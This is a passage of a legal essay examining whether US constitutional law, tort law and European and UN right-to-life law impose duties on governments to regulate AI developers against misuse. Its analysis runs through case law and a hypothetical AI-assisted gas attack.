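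According to her complaint, which the Court assumed to be true, her husband took their three daughters, aged ten, nine and seven, from outside her home one evening in June 1999. She called the police at about 7:30. An hour later her husband told her by phone that he had the girls at an amusement park in Denver, and she asked the police to look for him there. They told her to wait until ten o'clock, and later to wait until midnight. At 12:50 she filed a report at the station, and the officer who took it then went to dinner. At 3:20 her husband drove to the station and opened fire. The police killed him and found the girls' bodies in his truck.

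Gonzales argued that Colorado had given her an entitlement to enforcement, that the entitlement was a form of property, and that the police had taken it away without seriously considering her requests. She lost by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia gave three reasons, any of which would have been enough:

1. The law did not truly require an arrest. American police have always had discretion about whom to arrest, even under statutes with the word "shall," because they lack the resources to enforce everything.
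2. A duty to arrest would not necessarily have been a duty to Gonzales. Criminal law normally serves the public as a whole, and the statute gave her no power to demand an arrest.
3. An entitlement to enforcement might not count as property anyway, since it has no clear monetary value and she would have benefited only indirectly from action against someone else.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, replied in dissent that if Gonzales had hired a security firm, her contract with it would certainly have been property, and that Colorado could create the equivalent by statute. He also noted that many states had passed mandatory-arrest laws in the 1980s and 1990s because the police had so often used their discretion to ignore domestic violence. Scalia's reading gave those legislatures much less than they had apparently voted for. Stevens would have asked Colorado's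 supreme court to resolve any doubt about what the state's law meant.

A resident who based a constitutional claim on an AI statute under which an agency "shall inspect" every frontier developer would probably lose, as Gonzales did. Scalia stressed that Colorado could still let victims sue under state law, and he cited courts in Oregon, Tennessee and New York that had allowed similar claims. International bodies have been more receptive to claims like hers. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights later found that the failure to protect the girls had violated their right to life, according to WordDisk's *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales*, though American courts don't treat its findings as binding. The European Court of Human Rights regularly enforces positive obligations of this kind.

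### Custody and state-created danger

Two exceptions survive *DeShaney*. The first is custody. A state that locks somebody up must provide food, medical care and reasonable safety, because it has taken away that person's ability to look after himself. This exception covers prisoners and patients whom the state has committed to hospital against their will, but it would cover hardly any of the people an AI-assisted attack might injure.

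The other exception, state-created danger, comes from Rehnquist's remark that Wisconsin "played no part" in creating the dangers Joshua faced and had not made him more vulnerable to them. Lower courts inferred that the result might differ if officials had done either. In one Indiana case, Amylyn Slaymaker's husband beat her with a gun in July 2019. A police officer persuaded him to go to a hospital by assuring him he could leave when he liked, then told Slaymaker the hospital would hold him for 24 hours. She went home, and her husband came back and killed her in her sleep. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed her estate's claim against the officer to proceed because he had given her a false sense of safety.

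Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, and the courts word the test differently. The Third Circuit's *Section 1983* (2026), a set of model jury instructions, governs claims in Delaware's federal courts. California's federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights—Fourteenth Amendment—Due Process—State-Created Danger*. Both circuits require a plaintiff to prove all four elements.

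| Element | Third Circuit (Delaware) | Ninth Circuit (California) |
|---|---|---|
| What the official did | Created a danger to the plaintiff or made her more vulnerable to one | Took an affirmative step that exposed the plaintiff to a danger she would not otherwise have faced |
| Who was in danger | The plaintiff, or a definable group that included her, rather than the general public | The plaintiff in particular |
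| State of mind | Usually deliberate indifference, if there was time to think; more blame is necessary for hurried decisions | Deliberate indifference to a known or obvious danger |
| Link to the injury | A foreseeable and fairly direct result | A foreseeable injury that the official's act caused |

Deliberate indifference is worse than carelessness. It broadly means that an official knew about a serious risk and disregarded it, although the Third Circuit has not decided whether it can be enough that the official should have known about the risk.

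Most claims based on poor regulation would fail because the officials' conduct is too remote from the injury or because the people in danger are not a specific enough group. In Erie, Pennsylvania, officials subsidised the rent of an apartment but did not enforce rules requiring smoke detectors and a second exit, and a fire killed people there. The Third Circuit dismissed the claim because too much time and too many other events separated the officials' conduct from the deaths. When a mother sued over an injury she suffered while visiting her violent son in a psychiatric hospital, the same court held that encouraging the visit was not enough to make a doctor answerable for the danger.

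A mother sued Seattle after her son died in a neighbourhood from which the city had withdrawn its police during protests. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim because the lawlessness threatened everybody there rather than her son in particular. But it allowed a claim over the death of a prison guard from COVID-19 after officials moved 122 inmates into his prison from one with an outbreak. The court evidently considered a danger to the staff of one prison more specific than a danger to everyone in several city blocks. A bioweapon that might kill anyone in the country would be much closer to the Seattle case.

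The exception may not last. In *Brief in Opposition*, written for Slaymaker's estate, Landenwich (2025) counts eleven circuits that accept it. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has declined to adopt it but hasn't ruled it out. The officer's lawyers argued that the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had rejected it, which Landenwich disputes. In their *Reply Brief* (2025), they called the exception's validity a "live controversy." Some judges doubt it even in circuits that accept it. One opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Murguia v. Langdon* (2023) criticises the doctrine's "opaque origins" and notes the Supreme Court's recent reluctance to recognise rights that the Constitution doesn't mention. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Slaymaker case, which left the exception in place without endorsing it (SCOTUSblog,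 *Estate of Te'Juan Johnson v. Rakes*, 2025).

### Immunity, and duties owed to nobody in particular

A plaintiff with a valid constitutional claim cannot sue the state itself under Section 1983, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that a state is not a "person" under that statute. She has to sue individual officials, who can plead qualified immunity. This protects them unless earlier cases had made it clear that what they did was illegal, and an earlier case about officials and AI models would be hard to find.

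Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government for damages without its consent, limits ordinary negligence claims against governments. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for the negligence of federal employees where a private person would be liable under local law. The Act excludes claims for injuries in foreign countries and, under its discretionary-function exception, claims over decisions based on policy judgments. For example, nobody can sue under the Act over how many lighthouses the Coast Guard decides to run. But in 1955 the Supreme Court let a towing company sue after the Coast Guard had allegedly let the lamp go out in a lighthouse it had chosen to run.

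Many states also apply the public duty rule, under which a duty to protect the public is not owed to any particular person. The harshest well-known example is *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981). Two women heard intruders attacking their housemate and called the police, who knocked on the door, got no answer and left. The women called again, and the police promised help but sent nobody. Believing that officers had arrived, the women called out to their housemate and revealed their location to the intruders, who held all three captive for fourteen hours. The court ruled 4–3 that the police had owed no duty to these women as individuals. Courts in many states make an exception where officials promised help to a specific person who then relied on it, but the District's court didn't think the calls were enough to create a duty.

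*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) limits lawsuits that seek to make a regulator act rather than pay damages. Prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its money and staff, and knows better than a judge which cases it can win. Courts can review the decision if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court did not decide whether they could also review it if an agency had abandoned its responsibilities altogether.

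### How a statute can create a duty

Congress can take away regulators' discretion, as *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows. In 1979 a two-month-old baby, Kevan Berkovitz, caught polio from an oral polio vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family sued the federal government, which had licensed the vaccine and approved the release of the batch he received. The government argued unsuccessfully that the discretionary-function exception covered everything regulators do.

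The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what to do, the exception doesn't apply, because the official had no discretion to exercise. If the official did have a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind that calls for a policy judgment. Under the licensing rules, the agency had to receive certain test data from the manufacturer before issuing a licence. The family alleged that the agency had issued a licence without receiving the data, and the Court let this claim go forward. The family would have had a much weaker case if they had only accused the agency of setting its safety standards too low.

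*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) shows that a statute can also force an agency to consider a danger it would rather leave alone. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency "shall" set standards for new-vehicle pollutants that, in its judgment, endanger public health or welfare. The agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because it thought regulation would interfere with the president's wider climate policy. Massachusetts, which was losing coastal land to the sea, challenged the refusal and won 5–4.

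The Court distinguished a refusal to make rules from a refusal to enforce them in a particular case, which *Heckler* generally protects from judicial review. Refusals to make rules are less frequent, and agencies have to explain them publicly. The judgment required the agency to decide whether the gases were dangerous, or to give a reason based on the statute for not deciding, but it did not order the agency to regulate them. The agency found in 2009 that the gases were dangerous, and a later administration set out to withdraw that finding. No federal statute gives any agency a similar instruction about AI models, so a state would have no comparable basis for forcing an agency to consider their dangers.

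### State constitutions that promise more

Some state constitutions do impose duties to protect. Montana's gives residents a right to a "clean and healthful environment" and requires the state to maintain and improve that environment for present and future generations. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), sixteen young people challenged a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. The Montana Supreme Court struck the law down 6–1. Montana argued that its emissions were too small to affect the climate, but the court did not accept that other people's pollution excused the state's own.

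This reasoning would help answer the claim that Delaware can ignore AI risk because other states would charter the same companies. But the court only stopped the legislature from forbidding agencies to consider emissions. It awarded the plaintiffs no damages and did not order any cut in emissions. The right also concerns the environment, so it would have to be read broadly to cover a chemical attack on a building.

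The opening section of California's constitution lists privacy and "pursuing and obtaining safety" among people's inalienable rights. Californians can sue over privacy, even against private companies, but no California court appears to have read "safety" as a duty on the state to protect people from crime. The courts have been cautious even about a more specific provision, which gives students and staff an inalienable right to safe schools. In *Leger v. Stockton Unified School District* (1988), a student relied on that right after an outsider beat him in a school restroom. An appeals court held that the provision stated a general principle without rules for applying it, and so gave him no claim for damages. He could still sue for ordinary negligence, because a school has a special responsibility for its pupils.

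### An attack in Sacramento

Suppose a man uses a Delaware company's AI model to plan a gas attack on a concert hall in Sacramento. The attack leaves Elena, a Californian in the audience, with permanent lung damage. A year earlier, the company had sent officials in Delaware, California and Washington a report stating that its model could help a novice make the gas. Ten days before the attack, the company told the Sacramento police that a named user had been asking how to fill a crowded building with the gas. The police filed the message and did nothing else.

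Warnings like these are plausible. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, describes how OpenAI suspended the account of Jesse Van Roostelaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, in June 2025 but decided not to tell the police because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk. In February 2026 she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge that left nine people dead, including herself. Lior would give AI companies a duty to protect people in some such cases. If legislatures or courts imposed that duty, the police would receive far more warnings.

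Elena's constitutional claim against the police would fail under *DeShaney* because all they did was fail to act on a danger they knew about. She wasn't in custody, and nobody in government took a step that put her in danger. Delaware's officials did accept the company's filing and collect its fees, but in the Third Circuit her claim against them would fail for the same reason the Erie claim did, because years of work by engineers and a stranger's crime came between the charter and her injury. The charter also put her in no more danger than anybody else. California's officials could cite the Seattle case.

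Elena would have a stronger case if an officer had lied to the hall's manager by saying the suspect was in custody, and the manager had gone ahead with the concert for that reason. This would resemble what happened to Slaymaker, and the danger would be limited to the audience in one building. Elena would still have to overcome the officer's qualified immunity.

Elena could also try state law. Since *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), a state cannot be sued in another state's courts unless it consents, so she would have to sue Delaware in Delaware. Delaware has waived its immunity mainly for losses that its insurance programme covers. California allows claims against public bodies only where a statute provides for them, and its statutes rule out liability for failing to pass a law, enforce one or make an arrest. The California case that gives Lior's article its title made therapists responsible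 for protecting people whom their patients threaten. But the court held that the police had no such duty to the victim, even though they had briefly detained the man who later killed her. Sacramento's police had not even met Elena's attacker.

The discretionary-function exception would protect federal officials who read the company's report and decided that other dangers were more urgent. Elena also couldn't have forced them to act before the attack, because if an agency had the power to restrict the model but no instruction to use it, *Heckler* would protect its decision to leave the company alone. She would be left with claims against the company and against the attacker, who is probably in prison and has little money.

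### A licensing law would change the result

Suppose instead that, before the attack, Congress had barred agencies from licensing a frontier model until they received the results of a specified test of whether the model helps with chemical weapons. If an official licensed the company's model without those results, Elena's case would resemble the Berkovitz family's. Because the law left the official no choice, the discretionary-function exception would not apply.

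She could still lose. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers only conduct for which a private person would be liable, so she would need a comparable case in California law, such as that of an inspector who agrees to check a product for other people's safety and does it carelessly. She would also have to show that the results would have stopped the licence and that the attacker could not have carried out the attack with another model. But the law would give her a claim to argue, which she would not have without it.

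A detailed safety law therefore exposes a government to more claims than having no law, because an official can miss any step it requires. This is a poor reason for cautious legislators to do nothing, since they can avoid most of the exposure by writing "may" instead of "shall," or by adding an immunity, as California has for careless inspections of other people's property. The agency would then have the power to protect the public, but Elena would again have no way to make it pay damages for failing to use that power.

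## Öneryıldız v. Turkey: the right to life and dangerous activities

A European injured because officials ignored a danger can bring a kind of claim that *DeShaney* bars Americans from bringing. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries, begins "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights reads this as requiring governments to protect people from companies, criminals and accidents as well as from their own officials. The treaty binds France, where Mistral is incorporated, and Britain, where many of Google's AI researchers work, but not the United States.

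### A warning about methane

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip of about 35 hectares on a hillside in Istanbul's Ümraniye district. Four districts had sent their household waste there since the early 1970s, and the city council was in charge of the site. The nearest homes were then about 3.5 kilometres away, but over the next two decades poor families built houses in the valley below without permission. Maşallah Öneryıldız built his in 1988 and lived there with twelve close relatives.

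In April 1991 the district council was preparing to sue the city and the other three districts over the tip, and asked a court to appoint experts to inspect the site. They reported on 7 May that homes stood fifty metres from the mountain of refuse with no wall or fence in between, and that nothing on the site would stop the methane in the rotting waste from exploding. They added "May God preserve us," because an explosion could do great damage to the homes. All four councils had the report by the end of the month. In June the Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the city, the district and the Istanbul governor to fix the problems.

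Instead, the city and two of the districts asked the court to set the report aside, then let the matter drop. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city opposed the request, partly because his own council had done nothing to clean up the tip. By then the city had commissioned plans for modern sites, and Ümraniye announced that it would ban dumping from 15 May 1993. The methane exploded on 28 April, and refuse slid down the hill and buried about ten homes, killing 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

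Experts working for the public prosecutor gave a quarter of the blame each to the city, the district and the residents. They gave an eighth each to the environment ministry and the national government, which had encouraged such settlements by repeatedly legalising them. A criminal court convicted the mayors of Istanbul and Ümraniye of neglecting their duties and gave them suspended fines of about €9.70. Another court awarded Öneryıldız and his children about €2,300, which they had still not received when the Strasbourg court ruled in November 2004.

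### What the court required

Turkey argued that it had no duty to take preventive measures unless the danger was immediate, that moving a huge rubbish tip or thousands of people takes years, and that Öneryıldız had knowingly settled near the tip illegally. Its lawyers also warned that, if he won, living near an airport or a nuclear power station might be enough for a claim.

The court disagreed, finding that the risk of an explosion had existed well before 1991 and could only grow while the dumping continued, and that officials at several levels knew or ought to have known about it. They had also let the family live there undisturbed for about five years, while charging residents council tax and fees for public services. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to prevent the deaths and by failing to respond to them properly.

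The ruling covers "any activity, whether public or not" that may put lives at stake, and above all industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. It requires a government to do five things about them:

1. Make rules that suit the particular activity and its level of risk. The rules must govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must oblige everyone concerned to take practical precautions.
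2. Give the public information about the danger.
3. Have procedures for finding technical faults and mistakes by the people in charge.
4. Take preventive measures when officials know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to people's lives.
5. If people die, investigate promptly and independently without waiting for relatives to complain, and prosecute if the findings justify it.

Meeting one of these duties doesn't excuse a state from the others. Turkey had not told the residents about the methane, but the court said that a warning would not have been enough without practical measures. Compensation would not have been enough either, because a state may have to prosecute officials who fully realise what is likely to happen and still don't use their powers. The mayors' trial was inadequate because it dealt only with neglect of duty and did not decide whether they were responsible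 for the deaths.

The duty must not put "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, who have to choose among many priorities with limited money. The court said it would not replace their views on how to run Istanbul with its own. Turkey still lost because a system of pipes to let the gas out could have prevented the explosion without a serious diversion of public money, and Turkey's own regulations already required one.

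A government could rely on the same limit against a demand that it make every AI model incapable of misuse. It would have more trouble explaining why it had no rules on testing or security, since those cost little compared with the size of the industry.

The court thought Turkey's duty was stronger because the authorities had set up the tip and authorised its operation. A state that licensed a particular AI model would be in a similar position, but one that only issued the company's charter would not. Still, the duty to regulate applies even if the state didn't create the danger, so under the European approach a government can't defend itself just by showing that a private company acted alone.

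### Dangers to particular people

The European court applies a narrower test, from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), when the police fail to stop an attacker. A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and over several months the school and the family reported increasingly alarming behaviour to the police. In March 1988 the teacher shot Ahmet and killed his father. The court held that a state breaches the right to life in such a case only if the authorities "knew or ought to have known at the time" of a real and immediate risk to an identified person or persons, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost this part of their case because the court didn't think that, at any decisive stage, the police had enough evidence that lives were at immediate risk.

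The test is narrow because the police can't guard everyone who might be in danger. But under *Osman*, states must also have effective criminal laws and a system to enforce them. In *Öneryıldız*, the Court developed this more general duty for dangerous industries. A government has to regulate an explosives factory even though no one can know in advance which neighbours an explosion would kill.

Both duties would matter if Elena, the concertgoer from Sacramento, had instead been at a concert hall in Lyon and the attacker had used Mistral's model to plan the gas attack. A report that the model could help a novice make the gas would be relevant to France's general duty to regulate. The message telling the police that a named user wanted to fill a crowded building with gas would be relevant to the narrower duty, although the police would not have known who would be in the audience.

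The court has relaxed that last requirement for some mass attacks. *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017) concerned the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. The authorities had learned several days earlier that terrorists were planning an attack in the area, linked to the start of the school year. The court held that this information was specific enough to oblige them to act, though they did not know which school or which people would be attacked. Elena would therefore have a reasonable case against the French police.

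### From mudslides to buried waste

*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) extended the general duty to natural disasters. In July 2000 mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus and killed at least eight people. Mud had damaged the town's protective dam the year before, and a research institute had asked officials to repair it and set up warning posts. Officials did neither, and the court found that Russia had violated the right to life. It repeated the *Öneryıldız* rules on licensing and supervision, but said that governments deserve more latitude over natural events than over dangerous human activities. AI is a human activity, so a government that neglected its risks would get less latitude than Russia did.

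In these cases the cause of the deaths was not in doubt. The European Court of Human Rights faced a harder situation in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). Since at least 1988, criminal gangs, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste on private land around Naples and Caserta. The affected area, the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), has 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million people. Parliamentary inquiries had raised concerns about both the dumping and rising cancer rates by 1996, but Italy passed no substantial law to address the problem until December 2013.

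Italy's main defence was that no applicant could prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. Heri (2025) points out in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* that earlier claimants under Article 2 had repeatedly lost for this reason. This time the court ruled that the applicants didn't need such proof, because the waste posed a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life. The court also considered the risk imminent, because the applicants had lived for years in places that Italy had officially listed as polluted.

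The court took what it called a precautionary approach. Italy had a duty to protect a person even without scientific certainty about the effects on that person's health, and an important part of that duty was finding out how large the risk was. Heri reports the court's reasoning that a state could otherwise escape its duty by denying that there was a problem. Italy therefore had to survey the contamination and manage the risks it found, study the effects on people's health, combat the dumping, and tell residents about the risks. The court left Italy a wide choice of methods but found that it had acted far too slowly, and gave it two years to carry out a comprehensive strategy with independent monitoring. The Council of Europe's *‘Terra dei Fuochi’ pollution case* reports that the committee of governments supervising the judgment has since welcomed Italy's prompt adoption of a strategy.

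The judgment helps the case for a duty over AI because those responsible for the harm were private, numerous and already breaking the law, much like people who misuse a model. It also makes it harder for a government that has never tried to measure a danger to plead ignorance of it. But the court was uncertain only about how a known danger had affected particular people. Italy did not dispute that dioxins and heavy metals can threaten health. The court did not say that a government must act when scientists disagree about whether a danger exists.

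### General Comment 36 and companies with business abroad

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with more than 170 parties including the United States, also protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors compliance with the treaty and publishes its interpretations as "general comments." These don't bind states the way a court judgment does, but courts often give them weight.

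General Comment 36, published in 2019, says the right to life requires states to use due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats," and that states can violate the right even if nobody dies. They must protect people from private organisations as well as from officials, through measures that include continuous supervision, though the measures must not put a disproportionate burden on the state. The comment also says governments should address general dangers in society, such as gun violence, industrial accidents and epidemics. It endorses a precautionary approach only in a passage about climate change and other environmental damage.

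The committee says states must make sure that activities in their territory respect the right to life of people elsewhere, if the effect on those people is direct and reasonably foreseeable. This includes the activities of "corporate entities based in their territory or subject to their jurisdiction." OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, since they are incorporated in Delaware and managed from California. On the committee's reading, the United States should therefore regulate them partly for the sake of people abroad.

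Applied to Alibaba, the passage would place the treaty duty on Britain, which, unlike China, has no access to the company's engineers. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and Britain has ratified the covenant and extended it there. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

The committee's decision in *Yassin v. Canada* (2017) shows how hard it is to win a case on this basis. Palestinian villagers complained about two companies registered in Quebec that had built housing in an Israeli settlement on what the villagers said was their land. The committee accepted that a state must sometimes ensure that companies under its jurisdiction don't violate rights abroad, especially if the violations are serious. But it refused to consider the complaint further because the villagers had not given it enough information to show that Canada was responsible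 for a lack of diligence. Foreign victims of an AI-assisted attack would also have to show a sufficient link between their injury and something the developer's home state should have done.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, put these materials together into an argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They are concerned with human extinction rather than smaller disasters, and especially with the possibility that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Their argument goes roughly like this:

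1. Many experts think that AI might cause human extinction. Others disagree, and nobody can give reliable odds.
2. Under the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. This principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have extended it to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. It is now a general principle of international law, and it covers AI.
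4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies, and human rights bodies have started to apply precaution to that right.
5. States must therefore assess the threat from AI and regulate its developers now, without waiting for proof or for a new treaty.

The argument needs both the right to life and the precautionary principle. The right to life alone might not cover a danger that many scientists consider imaginary. The precautionary principle alone would be difficult to enforce because an international court with authority to apply it is often hard to find, whereas several courts and committees hear human rights complaints. The duty has to fall on states because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, companies have no direct obligations under international human rights law.

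They take the content of the duty mainly from the European cases, so it includes making rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. It also includes a duty to investigate and prosecute after an AI-related attack, provided enough people survive to hold a trial. They don't say which activities a state should license or how strict the rules should be.

One case they cite for the fourth step, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), supports it less than it seems to. The Human Rights Committee considered a danger to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had that time to protect the islanders. Australia lost on other grounds, involving the islanders' homes and culture. A government accused of ignoring the risk of an AI catastrophe could also argue that it still has time, although this defence would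 get weaker as the systems became more capable.

### Weak and strong versions of precaution

The precautionary principle can be a permission or an obligation, and Druzin and colleagues discuss both. The weak version permits a government to restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful, so it is mostly useful as a defence. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held in 2001 that governments setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from respected sources. A country that kept out a foreign AI model could make a similar argument. But this version wouldn't help a citizen who wanted the country to act, because it doesn't require the government to do anything.

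The strong version obliges governments to act. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that legislators had to act once they learned of serious scientific information about a possible danger from a fairly new product. An international tribunal has likewise held that a state fails to show due diligence if it disregards plausible signs of risk, though its opinion was about seabed mining.

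Some supporters go further and would make the developer prove that a product is safe. In the 1982 World Charter for Nature, the UN General Assembly said that activities whose possible harm people don't fully understand "should not proceed." In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof in this way. Druzin and colleagues concede that the idea lacks enough international support, but they would still apply it to AI, keeping products off the market until people fully understood their possible harms.

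Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so a rule against AI models that are not fully understood would prohibit all of them, including those people already use at work. Such a rule is hard to reconcile with the European Court of Human Rights' position that the duty to protect life must not place a disproportionate burden on the authorities. The argument for a legal duty is more plausible if the duty only requires governments to investigate risks and take proportionate precautions.

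### Whether the principle is law

The third step is the weakest part of the argument. A principle generally binds states that haven't agreed to it in a treaty only if it is customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, or a general principle that legal systems widely recognise. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether precaution had reached either status, and noted that no international court had given an authoritative answer. In 2011 the seabed tribunal saw only "a trend" towards customary law. The 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice strengthened the connection between precaution and due diligence, but it concerned environmental harm.

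AI also isn't an environmental hazard in the usual sense, so the principle may not apply to it. Druzin and colleagues cite legal scholars who think the principle has spread to other subjects, but they also cite Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law it was still restricted to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that the principle was always about protecting people, because the 1992 Rio Declaration, its best-known source, puts human beings "at the centre of concerns." That is a reason to extend the principle to AI, but it isn't evidence that states have agreed to do so.

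The precautionary principle is better established in the European Union than in the United States. EU courts treat it as a general principle of EU law that covers health and consumer safety, while the United States has long preferred to speak of a precautionary "approach" to avoid implying that it is bound. The argument is therefore weakest for the United States, which has the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic.

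### Lost benefits and catastrophes

John McGinnis, an American law professor, thinks governments should not regulate AI for existential risk, even if they are allowed to. He argued in a 2022 handbook chapter, to which Druzin and colleagues respond, that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence. He thinks regulation would get in the way of those benefits, so he would postpone any rules aimed at this threat until regulators know more.

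Like the objection that nobody knows the odds, this counts against expensive restrictions more than against inquiries. Regulators won't necessarily learn more by waiting, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. A law that made developers report dangerous test results would slow them down only slightly and give regulators the knowledge McGinnis wants them to have. *Cannavacciuolo* is consistent with this, since Italy's first duty there was to assess the contamination. McGinnis also wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing ratings that treated some of their models as potentially able to help with biological weapons. Those ratings concern misuse rather than extinction, but they make it harder to argue that all regulation should wait for evidence.

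Critics of precaution often cite Cass Sunstein, who objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, because both regulating and not regulating create risks. But he made an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Under his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle," regulators should keep a large margin of safety against such events and choose the cheapest effective means of doing so.

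Druzin and colleagues are right that this supports precaution against an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't establish a legal duty, because Sunstein was recommending a policy to regulators rather than describing what international law requires. His principle also can't settle a case where each option might lead to a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is the best hope of stopping the next great epidemic could invoke it against slowing AI down. The principle therefore favours measures such as secure storage of dangerous models, which reduce one catastrophic risk without noticeably increasing another.

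### Known hazards and contested ones

It was well established that rotting waste gives off methane and that methane explodes when it mixes with air, and Turkey's officials could have looked this up. They also knew which homes were closest, and that pipes would vent the gas. Governments have no comparable knowledge about human extinction by AI. Experts disagree about whether it could happen and how. Druzin and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone knows how to align a superintelligent system with human goals, and a court can hardly blame a government for failing to install a safeguard that hasn't been invented.

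The European court has been unwilling to find a violation where officials did not clearly know of a danger. In *L.C.B. v. United Kingdom* (1998), a woman with leukaemia whose father had served at Christmas Island during Britain's nuclear tests there argued that the state should have warned her parents and monitored her health. She lost because the information available at the time did not require officials to act. Radiation was known to be hazardous, but there was no known link between a father's exposure and his child's cancer.

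The misuse of AI to make weapons falls between these cases. Nerve gas and smallpox are as well understood as methane, and officials can see without a theory of superintelligence that expert help might enable more people to make them. It is uncertain how much a given model adds to what a determined person could already find in a library. This uncertainty is closer to that in *Cannavacciuolo* than to the uncertainty about extinction, because the danger is familiar and a government can investigate the rest. Partial remedies also exist, such as testing, filters and checks on who gets access. The right to life is therefore a better basis for a duty to reduce misuse than for the duty that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden mainly want to establish.

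### Who can bring a claim

A person can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only as a victim of a violation, not on behalf of the public. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which puts older people at particular risk during heatwaves. Because climate change affects almost everyone, the court required individuals to show unusually intense exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. It rejected the four women's complaints because they didn't meet this test, but it let the association sue on its members' behalf and ruled in its favour.

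The European Court of Human Rights let an association represent individuals in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but an AI safety charity could not count on the same treatment. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court refused to let local associations represent residents, explaining that it had made the earlier exception because of special features of climate change, such as the burden on future generations. Heri doubts that pollution and climate change are so different, as did two of the judges, since both are widespread and have many sources. One could say the same of a risk from AI that threatens everyone. The individual applicants in *Cannavacciuolo* could proceed because they lived in the listed municipalities, while nine others failed because they couldn't show that they or their relatives had lived in affected areas. There is no equivalent list of places at special risk from AI, so before an attack, almost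 any claimant would be in the position of the four women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* who did not qualify as victims. After an attack, the injured and the relatives of the dead would have little trouble qualifying.

The convention gives people abroad less protection. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the court decided *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others*, in which six young people from Portugal complained about emissions from 33 countries. States owe duties under the convention to people within their jurisdiction, which usually means people in their territory. The applicants argued that the other 32 countries had control over emissions that harmed them in Portugal. The court held that this did not bring them within those countries' jurisdiction, partly because accepting the argument would give every country duties to people almost anywhere in the world. It also rejected the complaint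 against Portugal because the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts first.

If someone in Germany used Mistral's model to carry out a massacre there, the German victims would therefore probably have no claim against France under the convention. They could complain that Germany had failed to protect them, but Germany can't inspect Mistral's laboratory in Paris. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, by contrast, said in a 2017 opinion on the environment that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that began in their territory. The United States has never ratified the treaty that this court applies.

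The United States has ratified the covenant that General Comment 36 interprets, but on terms that leave victims little recourse. When it joined in 1992, it declared that the covenant's main articles were not self-executing, so a person can't sue under them in an American court unless Congress passes a law allowing it. It has also never accepted the procedure through which individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. And it maintains that the covenant protects only people who are both in a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, a view it repeated in 2017 when commenting on a draft of General Comment 36. The committee rejects that reading but can't compel the United States to change its position.

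Under the United States' interpretation of the covenant, people killed in another country with the help of an American model would have no rights against the United States. Elena, who was in Sacramento, would have a right to life that the United States accepts it must respect. She could mention that right in a letter to her senator, or send the committee evidence for its next periodic review of the United States, but she couldn't ask an American court or the committee to decide her case.

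## Delaware and OpenAI: what the state of incorporation can require

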